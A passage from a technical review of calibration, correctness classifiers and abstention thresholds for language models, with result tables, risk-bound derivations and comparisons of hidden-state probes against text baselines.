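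Xi and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for plain logistic regression. They tested their TriviaQA classifiers on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open (search queries) and SimpleQA (deliberately difficult questions), with ten sampled answers per question. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to the accuracy.

| Base model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, classifier | Brier, classifier | Brier, constant |
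|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.664 | 0.247 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.218 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 0.207 | 0.627 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.164 |
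| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 0.370 | 0.513 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.234 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 0.061 | 0.761 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.059 |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 46 percentage points lower on EntityQuestions than on TriviaQA, and the classifier's scores fell too, even though it had no new training data. The intercept condition does not cause this drop in scores, so the hidden states must carry information about correctness that means much the same on both datasets.

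On SimpleQA, the classifier's Brier score was worse than the constant's for both base models, although the classifier looks successful if one compares only the two ECE columns. Qwen3-14B gets 7% of these questions right, and giving every answer a score of 0.07 would have produced a better Brier score than the classifier did. The classifier still ranked Qwen's answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.704, so it could help decide which answers to withhold, whereas a constant gives every answer the same score.

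The Ministral figures come from a classifier on layer 21. Xi and colleagues chose this layer partly with validation questions from EntityQuestions and NQ-open, so these two datasets were not entirely new to the method. When they later chose the layer using only TriviaQA, they got layer 20, and the ECE on TriviaQA became 0.023. For Qwen3-14B, both ways of choosing gave the same layer.

The best layers for calibration were largely also the best for ranking, and on the datasets other than TriviaQA, results got worse in layers closer to the output. The 40 settings for Qwen3-14B that scored almost equally on TriviaQA validation questions also differed in calibration on the harder datasets. The worst ECE among them was 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA, about twice the values in the table. For Ministral, the worst on SimpleQA was 0.217. All of these are still far below the ECE of stated confidence,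 so the classifier's advantage does not depend on a lucky choice of settings.

Calibration can also depend on how the base model samples its answers. A higher sampling temperature makes less probable tokens more common. Xi and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. For Ministral, the old classifier then had an average ECE of 0.100, compared with 0.054 for a classifier chosen and fitted for the new temperature. Keeping the old classifier caused no such loss of calibration for Qwen3-14B.

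Grading errors are unlikely to explain the results. In a sample of 500 TriviaQA answers, Xi and colleagues reviewed by hand all 214 that did not exactly match a reference answer or one of its listed variants. They corrected two grades, which left the classifier's ECE at 0.036 and raised its AUROC only from 0.9621 to 0.9624. But the check covers only one dataset, and obscure names probably cause more grading problems on the harder datasets.

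A classifier can have a low ECE over all answers but large errors for an identifiable group. Xi and colleagues refitted the classifier on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and asked Qwen3-14B each test question with the options in four different orders. The classifier's overall ECE was 0.030, compared with 0.085 for stated confidence. On questions where the model's usual choice changed with the order, the model was right 42% of the time, but the classifier's score averaged 0.57 and stated confidence averaged 0.85. A user could find these questions by shuffling the options, without knowing the answers.

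The classifier's scores were much less reliable as probabilities on mathematics. Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA classifier for Qwen3-14B to MATH-500 without refitting it. They compared it with stated confidence on the 70% of answers for which they could extract a stated number, and 94.4% of these answers were right. The classifier ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.638 for stated confidence. But its ECE was 0.398 and its Brier score was 0.236, while assigning every answer a probability of 0.944 would have given a Brier score of 0.053. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, mostly because it was high for nearly every answer and nearly all the answers were right.

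The difference in accuracy between the two datasets does not fully explain the error. An ECE of 0.398 at this accuracy implies an average score between 0.55 and 0.66, which is lower than on TriviaQA, even though the model was right far more often. Adjusting the log-odds for the new accuracy, as one would after balanced training, would raise a score of 0.6 only to 0.90. This adjustment would also require graded answers to mathematics problems, and a developer who had those could fit Platt scaling instead. Xi and colleagues claim calibration only for factual questions.

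## Does better calibration improve abstention, and how is the threshold set?

Recalibrating a score usually improves abstention only by helping to set the threshold, because it leaves the answers in the same order. Platt scaling, for example, replaces each score $s$ with $\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is strictly increasing as long as the fitted slope is positive. The answers with $s\ge t$ are then exactly those with $\phi(s)\ge\phi(t)$, so the system can reach the same pairs of coverage and selective risk as before. If a clinic needs its system to answer 80% of questions and sets the threshold to match, recalibration doesn't change which questions the system answers or how many it gets wrong.

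### Where to cut

A user who sets the threshold from the losses for errors and abstentions, rather than from a target coverage, does need calibrated scores. A fraction $s$ of answers with a calibrated score of $s$ are correct, so Chow's rule applies directly to the score. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $c$, the best rule that uses only the score is to answer when $s\ge 1-c$. The user can apply this rule without grading any answers.

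With $c=0.3$, the threshold is 0.7. Five of the ten answers in the first section score at least 0.7, and one of these is wrong. The error adds a loss of 1, and the five abstentions add 0.3 each, for a total of 2.5, or 0.25 per question. Answering everything gives a loss of 0.40 per question, and answering nothing gives 0.30. A threshold of 0.85 would, by luck, have given 0.21 on these ten answers. If the scores were the exact probabilities, the expected loss per question would be 0.23 at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.24 at 0.85, and no other threshold would beat 0.7.

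The next table keeps the threshold at 0.7 but distorts the scores. All four sets of scores rank the answers identically, with an AUROC of 0.83.

| Scores | Answers given | Cost per question | Threshold that restores the original decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Square root | 7 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Fourth root | 9 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Fourth power | 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Taking the fourth root of the scores makes them so overconfident that the system does worse than one that never answers. Moving the threshold to 0.91 fully reverses this loss, but the user has to know that 0.91 is the correct threshold.

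A calibrated score can still be a poor one, because calibration only puts the threshold in the best place for that score. How low the loss can go depends on how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. With the constant score of 0.6 from the first section, the rule correctly withholds all ten answers, for a loss of 0.30. The square-root scores give a slightly lower loss, even though they are badly calibrated and have the wrong threshold.

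A user with graded answers can set the threshold without first calibrating the score, by trying several thresholds on those answers and keeping the one with the lowest loss. This amounts to calibrating the score at a single point, and the user must repeat the search whenever $c$ changes.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

How much could a better ranking achieve? Rabanser and Papernot compare a system with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the base model's accuracy is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $\kappa$ is

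$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\kappa\le a,\\ a/\kappa & \text{if }\kappa>a.\end{cases}$$

The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the accuracy of the answers the system gives. For the ten answers, $a$ is 0.6. At a coverage of 0.5, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2. At a coverage of 0.8, both accuracies are 0.75 and the gap is zero, because the two answers the system withholds are wrong. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC from the first section.

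Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- noise, when the input does not determine the right answer;
- a base model too weak to find the best answer;
- a score that ranks the answers in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a finite sample;
- practical faults, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

They give a formula for each and bound the gap by the sum, which they call an error budget. The list is useful, but the bound can fail as printed, because the term for a weak base model is zero for a model that always answers "yes", even if "no" is right 80% of the time. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible answer fixes this. The terms for noise and a weak model then cover every error among the accepted answers, and the ranking term counts some of those errors twice.

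For a fixed base model, an exact split into two parts is more informative. Let $A^*(\kappa)$ be the expected accuracy if the system accepted answers in order of their true correctness probability, and $A(\kappa)$ the expected accuracy with the score it has. Then

$$\text{gap}(\kappa)=\big[\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(\kappa)-A^*(\kappa)\big]+\big[A^*(\kappa)-A(\kappa)\big].$$

Only the second bracket depends on the score. Take again the two equally large groups of answers, one 95% right and the other 45% right, and suppose the score cannot distinguish them. At a coverage of 0.5, accuracy is 0.70 with this score, 0.95 with the best achievable order, and 1 in the ideal case. A better score could therefore remove 0.25 of the 0.30 gap, but the other 0.05 would remain with any score.

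The experiments agree with the ordering argument. Rabanser and Papernot trained networks on CIFAR-100 and compared plain softmax confidence with a temperature-scaled version and with a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. For a small convolutional network, Rabanser and Papernot report these results:

| Score | ECE | Excess AURC |
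|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but hardly changed the gap. The ensemble was somewhat less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network but had a clearly smaller gap. Better scores may not explain all of that gain, because averaging five networks also changes some of the answers.

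They found the same pattern in a smaller test on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion weights. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on multiple-choice questions without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. Question difficulty mattered far more than either method. On MMLU, the excess AURC was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest, compared with 0.107 overall. The figure for easy questions is low partly because there are few errors to rank, and even a poor score has a small excess AURC when almost every answer is right.

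### When recalibration changes the order

Temperature scaling can change the order of softmax confidences slightly when there are more than two classes. Let $z_{\max}$ be the largest of the model's raw values for an input. Softmax confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne \max} e^{(z_j-z_{\max})/T}}.$$

The sum runs over all the other classes, and it matters whether the top class has one close rival or several distant ones. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example with two inputs, one with raw values of −2, −3 and −3 and the other with 0, −0.1 and −3.

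| Temperature | Two equal rivals, 1 behind | One close rival, one distant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

A system allowed only one answer would answer the first input at $T=1$ and the second at $T=3$. Such swaps happen only between closely matched inputs, so they usually have little effect on abstention. A correctness classifier has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so the sum has a single term and temperature scaling can't change the order.

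Methods that group scores lose part of their ranking. Histogram binning divides the scores into fixed intervals and gives every answer in an interval the same new score, the interval's accuracy. Splitting the ten answers at 0.55 gives the top six a score of 0.83 and the bottom four 0.25. The ECE, computed with the same two groups, falls from 0.06 to zero, but the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.79. A system that can answer only three of the ten questions would have got all three right using the original scores. Because the top six are now tied, it must choose three of them at random, and its expected selective risk rises from 0 to 0.17.

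Isotonic regression usually loses less of the scores' order than histogram binning, because it merges scores only where the graded answers contradict that order. Rabanser and Papernot list both methods among those that leave the gap unchanged, but also advise against histogram binning because it destroys the order within each interval. The second statement is the accurate one, since a function that never decreases can still map different scores to the same value. They also cite Le-Coz and colleagues, who found in 2024 that histogram binning and two methods that rescale each class separately consistently lowered AUROC.

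Calibration can improve the ranking of answers if it uses more information than the score. In the example with two groups of answers, giving every answer a score of 0.7 is calibrated overall. Calibrating within each group changes the scores to 0.95 and 0.45, which ranks the more accurate group higher. Multicalibration means calibrating within many such groups. The groups don't need names and can come from patterns in the model's hidden states, so a correctness classifier that reads internal features does something similar.

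Rabanser and Papernot use this connection to test a network's own confidence. They train a small second network on the features of the last inner layer to predict errors, and check whether its squared error is lower than the confidence score's. During training on CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over softmax confidence grew considerably, with or without temperature scaling, but it stayed near zero for ensembles. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the advantage stayed near zero for every method. Better calibration alone can also lower the squared error, so the test does not measure ranking separately. The result for temperature-scaled confidence is more convincing because temperature scaling had already removed most of the calibration error.

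### Training methods that calibrate but rank worse

Some calibration methods change how the base model is trained, and these can make abstention worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several on image classifiers in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1. Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Earlier work had found that all three improve calibration.

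The table shows the results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of wrong predictions accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones.

| Training | AURC | AUROC | Wrong predictions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0099 | 0.908 | 45% |
| Mixup | 0.0151 | 0.869 | 41% |
| Label smoothing | 0.0245 | 0.819 | 45% |
| Focal loss | 0.0107 | 0.907 | 46% |

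Label smoothing more than doubled the AURC. Zhu and colleagues explain that calibration methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can push the scores of right and wrong predictions closer together. Average confidence can fall to the correct level because the network has become less sure of every prediction, including those it should be sure of.

Mixup does better in the last column. At this threshold, it accepted fewer wrong predictions than standard training on all four networks that Zhu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, although the difference was sometimes well within the variation between runs. Its higher AURC must therefore come mostly from errors among the most confident predictions. Those errors would hurt a system that answers only the tenth of questions it is most confident about, but might not hurt one that withholds only its least confident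 few per cent of answers.

Zhu and colleagues also list temperature scaling among the methods that do not help. Rabanser and Papernot contrast this with a 2023 study of 523 ImageNet classifiers by Galil and colleagues, which found that temperature scaling could improve abstention. The two findings are compatible. Most of the damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiments comes from retraining the network, which can reorder the scores in any way. Temperature scaling does not change the network and makes only the small swaps described above, which may help or hurt. ImageNet's thousand classes also allow many more patterns of close and distant rivals than CIFAR-10's ten, so more swaps are possible. Whether calibration helps therefore depends on the method, and a lower ECE does not show whether the order of the scores has improved.

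*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) extends the negative finding to methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. These methods also often made it harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Both papers recommend training that ends in a "flat minimum", where small changes to the network's weights barely change its loss. Zhu and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and ranking, so the two goals need not conflict.

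### Miscalibrated scores from language models

Language models provide the opposite case, where scores are badly calibrated but still useful for abstention. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, each with two wordings of the instructions. Softmax confidence was consistently too high. For the ten most accurate models, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording. For the other four models, it did so in only 20 of 40.

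The most accurate model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average AUROC of 0.855, but SOLAR 10.7B had only 0.599, not far above the chance level of 0.5, even though it got 67% of the questions right. Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83). Calibration error had a correlation of −0.21 with accuracy, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as no relationship. They expect more capable models to rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated. But with only 14 models, a 95% interval for the −0.21 correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration might well improve with accuracy too. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

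Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost either 1 or 2 points. With calibrated scores, the best thresholds would have been 0.5 and 0.67, respectively. Since the scores were too high, they chose the threshold using 20 random questions with known answers, which substantially increased the total points compared with always answering. Twenty questions are enough to show that a threshold of 0.5 is far too low for an overconfident model, but too few to show that the error rate is below 2%.

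### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose a developer has a contract that allows at most 2% errors among the answers given. On a set of graded questions, one threshold accepts 500 answers, and 10 of them are wrong. The observed selective risk is exactly 2%, but the true risk might be higher and the sample lucky. The developer can ask how high the true risk $b$ could be before a result this good became unlikely. For $e$ errors in $n$ accepted answers, the upper bound is the value of $b$ that solves

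$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $e$ errors if each answer has a chance $b$ of being wrong. With $\delta=0.05$, 10 errors in 500 answers give a bound of about 3.4%. If the true risk were higher, 10 or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 3.4%, but can't claim that it meets the 2% in the contract.

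With no errors, the sum has only one term and the condition becomes $(1-b)^n=\delta$. Certifying a risk below 1% with 95% confidence requires $0.99^n$ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 accepted answers, all correct. The answers must be to separate questions that were not used to fit or recalibrate the classifier.

A developer who tries several thresholds on the same data and keeps the best one is more likely to choose one that passed by chance. If each of ten fixed thresholds has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%. Using $\delta=0.005$ for each keeps that chance at or below 5%. The bound for 10 errors in 500 then rises from 3.4% to about 4.2%, and certifying a risk below 1% takes 528 error-free answers instead of 299.

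Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method combines this bound with a search for the loosest acceptable threshold:

1. Sort the $m$ graded answers by score, and set a trial threshold that accepts the top half.
2. Count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute the upper bound with $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more answers. If not, raise it. Each move halves the range that remains.
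4. Stop after $k$ trials and use the loosest threshold that passed.

For 1,000 graded answers, $k$ is 10. Suppose the target is 5% and the top 500 answers contain 10 errors. The bound is 4.2%, so this threshold passes and the search moves on to the top 750. If these contain 40 errors, the observed risk is above 5%, so the threshold fails and the search tries the top 625. If these contain 20 errors, the observed risk is 3.2%, but the bound is about 5.5%, so this threshold also fails. The final threshold will accept between 500 and 625 answers.

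Dividing by ten does not strictly correct for this search, because each trial depends on the results of the earlier ones, so more than ten thresholds could have been tested. Listing the thresholds before looking at the grades avoids the problem. The developer can also test such a list from the strictest threshold to the loosest and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance. The list should start with a threshold that accepts a few hundred answers, since a smaller group can't pass a demanding test even if it contains no errors.

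A coverage requirement is easier to meet because it needs no grades, but chance affects it too. Rabanser and Papernot note that when the threshold is set using $m$ questions, the coverage in use differs from the target $\kappa$ by on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)/m}$, or about 1.8 percentage points for a target of 80% and 500 questions.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos et al., 2024) offers a different guarantee, but it requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The share of all questions that receive a wrong answer meets this requirement, because raising the threshold never adds an answer. Selective risk doesn't, because it can increase when a right answer is withheld.

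Let $e(t)$ be the number of wrong answers given at threshold $t$ among $n$ graded questions, including those the system withholds. The method chooses the lowest threshold with

$$\frac{e(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is then at most $\alpha$. If that question were already graded, the developer could choose the threshold from all $n+1$ questions so that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them received wrong answers. Any of the questions could equally well have been the new one, so its chance of receiving a wrong answer would also be at most $\alpha$. Because the new question is actually ungraded, the rule adds 1 to count it as an error, which makes the threshold at least as strict.

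With 500 graded questions and a limit of 2%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. This is much less strict than the binomial bound, but the guarantee is also weaker. It holds on average over the sets of graded questions that the developer might have drawn, so one particular set can produce a threshold with a higher risk. The limit also applies to the share of wrong answers among all questions, not only among those answered. If the system answers 40% of the questions and gives wrong answers to 2% of all questions, its selective risk is 5%.

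### Groups within the average

Both guarantees cover the average over the whole population, not how errors are distributed within it. Rabanser and Papernot warn that abstention can increase disparities between groups, a risk that Jones and colleagues had described in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). A system can become safer overall but worse for a minority. Suppose it receives 900 questions in English and 100 in Welsh.

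| | Answers given | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no abstention | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Welsh, no abstention | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| English, with threshold | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Welsh, with threshold | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The overall selective risk falls from 11% to under 4%, but for answers in Welsh it rises from 20% to 30%. This happens if the score ranks the Welsh answers badly, so the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Welsh speakers also get answers to only 40% of their questions, compared with 67% for English speakers.

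A developer can certify each group separately, but this takes much more data. Certifying a risk below 1% in each of five groups, with 95% confidence overall, takes 459 accepted answers per group, all correct, or 2,295 in total. Small groups may never supply that many. The developer also has to know which groups matter, and a group that nobody checked can still have a high error rate. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for refusing to serve people it would prefer to avoid, so they recommend documenting what happens to the questions a system declines to answer.

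The guarantees also assume that future questions come from the same population as the graded ones, and they can fail under distribution shift.

### A limit on the correct answers withheld

All these methods limit a system's errors. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) instead limits the number of correct answers that a system loses when a developer adds abstention. Users who rely on those answers may notice the loss even if overall accuracy barely changes. In one of Zhang's comparisons, a model retrained to abstain lost 62 previously correct answers and corrected 41 errors, so its accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points.

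Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer multiple-choice questions about images and tested the method on it. Some questions had no valid answer, for example because the correct option was missing or the image didn't match the question, so the right response was "none of the above". A linear classifier used the model's raw output values for the first answer token to estimate whether the question was answerable. If its score fell below a threshold, the system replaced the model's answer with "none of the above". The score estimates answerability rather than correctness, but the threshold can be chosen the same way for either.

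The threshold is the highest one that keeps the number of correct answers withheld within a set percentage of the answerable questions in the calibration data. There were 2,406 answerable questions, so a limit of 0.5% allowed the system to withhold 12 correct answers. For the ten answers in the first section, a limit of zero would put the threshold at 0.40, the lowest score of any correct answer. The system would then withhold only the two wrong answers that scored below 0.40.

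The table shows results on a separate set of 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions. The fine-tuned model alone responded correctly to 54.6% of the unanswerable ones.

| Limit on lost answers | Correct answers lost | Correct responses to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 66.8% |
| 0.25% | 5 | 71.8% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| 1% | 70 | 82.9% |
| No limit, threshold of 0.5 | 298 | 92.2% |

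At the 1% limit, the system lost 1.24% of the answers, so meeting a limit on the calibration data doesn't ensure meeting it on new data. Zhang offers a guarantee only for the limit of zero, using the same reasoning as conformal risk control. The calibration questions came from 183 groups of related images. A new group can lose a correct answer only if it contains one with a lower score than every correct answer in those 183 groups. If all 184 groups are equally likely to contain the lowest-scoring correct answer, the chance of this is at most 1/184, or 0.54%. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1.62%, by the formula for samples without errors.

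None of the 416 groups in the evaluation set lost a correct answer at the zero limit. Zhang had already used this set while developing the method, so the result is not an independent test. In a later check on 912 answerable questions about science diagrams, with the classifier and thresholds fixed beforehand, the system again lost no correct answers at either the zero or the 0.5% limit. At the 0.5% limit, correct responses to unanswerable questions rose from 21.7% to 66.1%.

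Zhang also tested a correctness classifier in the same procedure. It separated right from wrong responses well, with an AUROC of 0.904, but at the 0.5% limit it raised the share of correct responses to unanswerable questions only to 58.2%, compared with 74.1% for the answerability classifier. The comparison favours the answerability classifier because its training labels matched this measure. A good AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at a limit as strict as 0.5%, which depends almost entirely on the few right answers with the lowest scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the correctness classifier would have withheld 1,148 right answers, almost a quarter of those the model gave to answerable questions.

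A limit on lost answers suits a developer who wants to add abstention without taking answers away from existing users, but it doesn't limit the errors that remain. With the limit set at 0.5%, the system still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions and corrected none of the model's errors on answerable ones.

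## What does the classifier add to output probabilities and question difficulty?

A correctness classifier can rank answers well without having learned anything about the answers themselves. Models make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, long solutions are wrong more often than short ones, and a model may do better with one answer format than another. A classifier that has learned any of these patterns can have a high AUROC, but a developer might get much the same ranking from the text, without access to hidden states.

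### A score that recognises only the question

Suppose a base model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A classifier that uses only the question gives the same score to all ten answers to that question.

| Question | Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a right answer to the easy question scores above a wrong answer to the hard one. In another 18, both answers are to the same question, so they tie and count as half. The remaining pair is in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although it is 0.5 within each question.

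A larger test wouldn't reveal the problem. With 500 questions of each kind, the AUROC is still 0.90, and only 9,000 of the 25 million pairs compare two answers to the same question.

This score is still useful for abstention. It is perfectly calibrated, and answering only the easy question reduces the error rate from 50% to 10%. A classifier that also recognised the one wrong answer to the easy question could replace it with the right answer to the hard one and make no errors at the same coverage. If $p_q$ is the model's success rate on question $q$, a score equal to $p_q$ has an expected Brier score of

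$$\mathbb E\big[p_q(1-p_q)\big].$$

This is 0.09 in the example, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5. Information about individual answers could remove at most the remaining 0.09.

On real questions, the classifier may have few errors left to remove once question difficulty is accounted for. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B 4,000 factual questions ten times each, and only 1,019 of the questions received both right and wrong answers. For the other three quarters, a system would only need to know which questions to skip.

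Mixing datasets has a similar effect. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on eight sets of questions related to overseeing AI. The model got 8% of the questions right in a factual search set and 77% in a set about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. The accuracies they report imply that a score based only on which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.70 over all 3,147 questions, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within any set.

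### Baselines for text and difficulty

One way to control for these patterns is to train another classifier on features of the text and compare its performance with the original classifier's. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) did this for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The baseline used gradient-boosted trees on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were.

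The hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, compared with the baseline's 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one. Before the test, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a lead below 0.05 would not count as evidence that a classifier uses information in the hidden states. The classifier's lead was above zero for both models but below 0.05.

Another analysis used regression to remove the effects of five variables from the classifier's score: trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one. These variables therefore explain part of the ranking but leave a good deal of it unexplained.

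Hidden states had a larger advantage on factual questions. Xi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to trace length, stated confidence, the number of hesitations and token probabilities. Its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.858 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.948 for the hidden-state classifier. On the three other question sets, the regression averaged 0.697 and the hidden-state classifier 0.795. The larger advantage may be because a wrong factual answer, such as a birthplace, can look just like a right one, whereas a failing mathematical solution may show signs of trouble. It may also be partly due to the simpler baseline, since Subhnil and colleagues found that logistic regression did worse than boosted trees on their eleven text features.

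Comparing the classifier with a text baseline cannot prove that the hidden states contain information the text lacks. The base model computes its hidden states from the text, so a sufficiently capable baseline could in principle recover the same information. In practice, the result depends on which baseline a researcher chooses.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* illustrates this with logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The base model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion weights and runs each token through its 48 layers four times. The correctness classifier read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion, because the classifier could have checked that conclusion instead of predicting its correctness. The classifier's AUROC was 0.758, compared with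 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for this prediction, reached 0.770. The hidden states therefore did no better than DeBERTa, although a linear classifier takes much less computation to run once the base model has computed them.

The looped-model study then tested 1,164 harder puzzles with a baseline that accounted for question difficulty. The baseline included prompt length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and even which option was correct.

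| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. With the question features already included, the increase was only 0.053, with a 95% interval of −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero.

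The comparison with question features is too strict for abstention because the baseline uses facts a deployed system doesn't have, such as how many steps a proof needs and which option is correct. The hidden states alone did as well as the baseline without these facts. Even if the classifier only estimates difficulty, it is useful to a system that has no other way to get that estimate.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

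Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question keeps difficulty and format fixed. Xi and colleagues did this for the 1,019 questions that had both right and wrong answers among their ten samples. They also ranked the answers by frequency, the share of samples that gave the same answer. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | Classifier, all answers | Classifier, same question | Answer frequency, same question |
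|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| All four | not reported | 0.650 | 0.637 |

For Ministral-3-8B, the AUROC within questions was 0.637 for the classifier and 0.669 for answer frequency. The classifier provides some information about individual answers, but counting repeated answers provides about as much. However, counting requires ten answers, while the classifier can score a single one.

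Xi and colleagues also used the classifier to choose the highest-scoring of several sampled answers to each question. This was about as accurate as majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and much less accurate than an ideal selector, which picks a right answer whenever the samples contain one. The results were similar when they trained a model to state the classifier's scores itself. With 16 answers per TriviaQA question, choosing the most confident answer gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for majority voting and 87.2% for the ideal selector.

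In the looped-model study, hidden states added little when comparing answers to different questions, but the signal was somewhat stronger when comparing answers to the same question. On the harder puzzles, the classifier scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features.

These results don't conflict with those of Xi and colleagues. The 95% interval for the 74% runs from 64% to 83%, and their classifier did equally well on TriviaQA. Xi and colleagues also read the hidden states later, after the reasoning. That should make the task easier, so the difference probably comes from the questions.

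In logic puzzles, the classifier may be able to use a clue that factual questions lack, namely how early an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The classifier ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may mostly detect answers that conclude early. A classifier based on word frequencies did just as well on the 73 test pairs, ranking 75% of them correctly.

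The result also did not clearly extend beyond this model and task. The classifier correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school mathematics, and 57% of 102 pairs on the logic puzzles with a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Both intervals include 50%, the chance level, but they are too wide to rule out a modest effect.

### Do models know more than their answers reveal?

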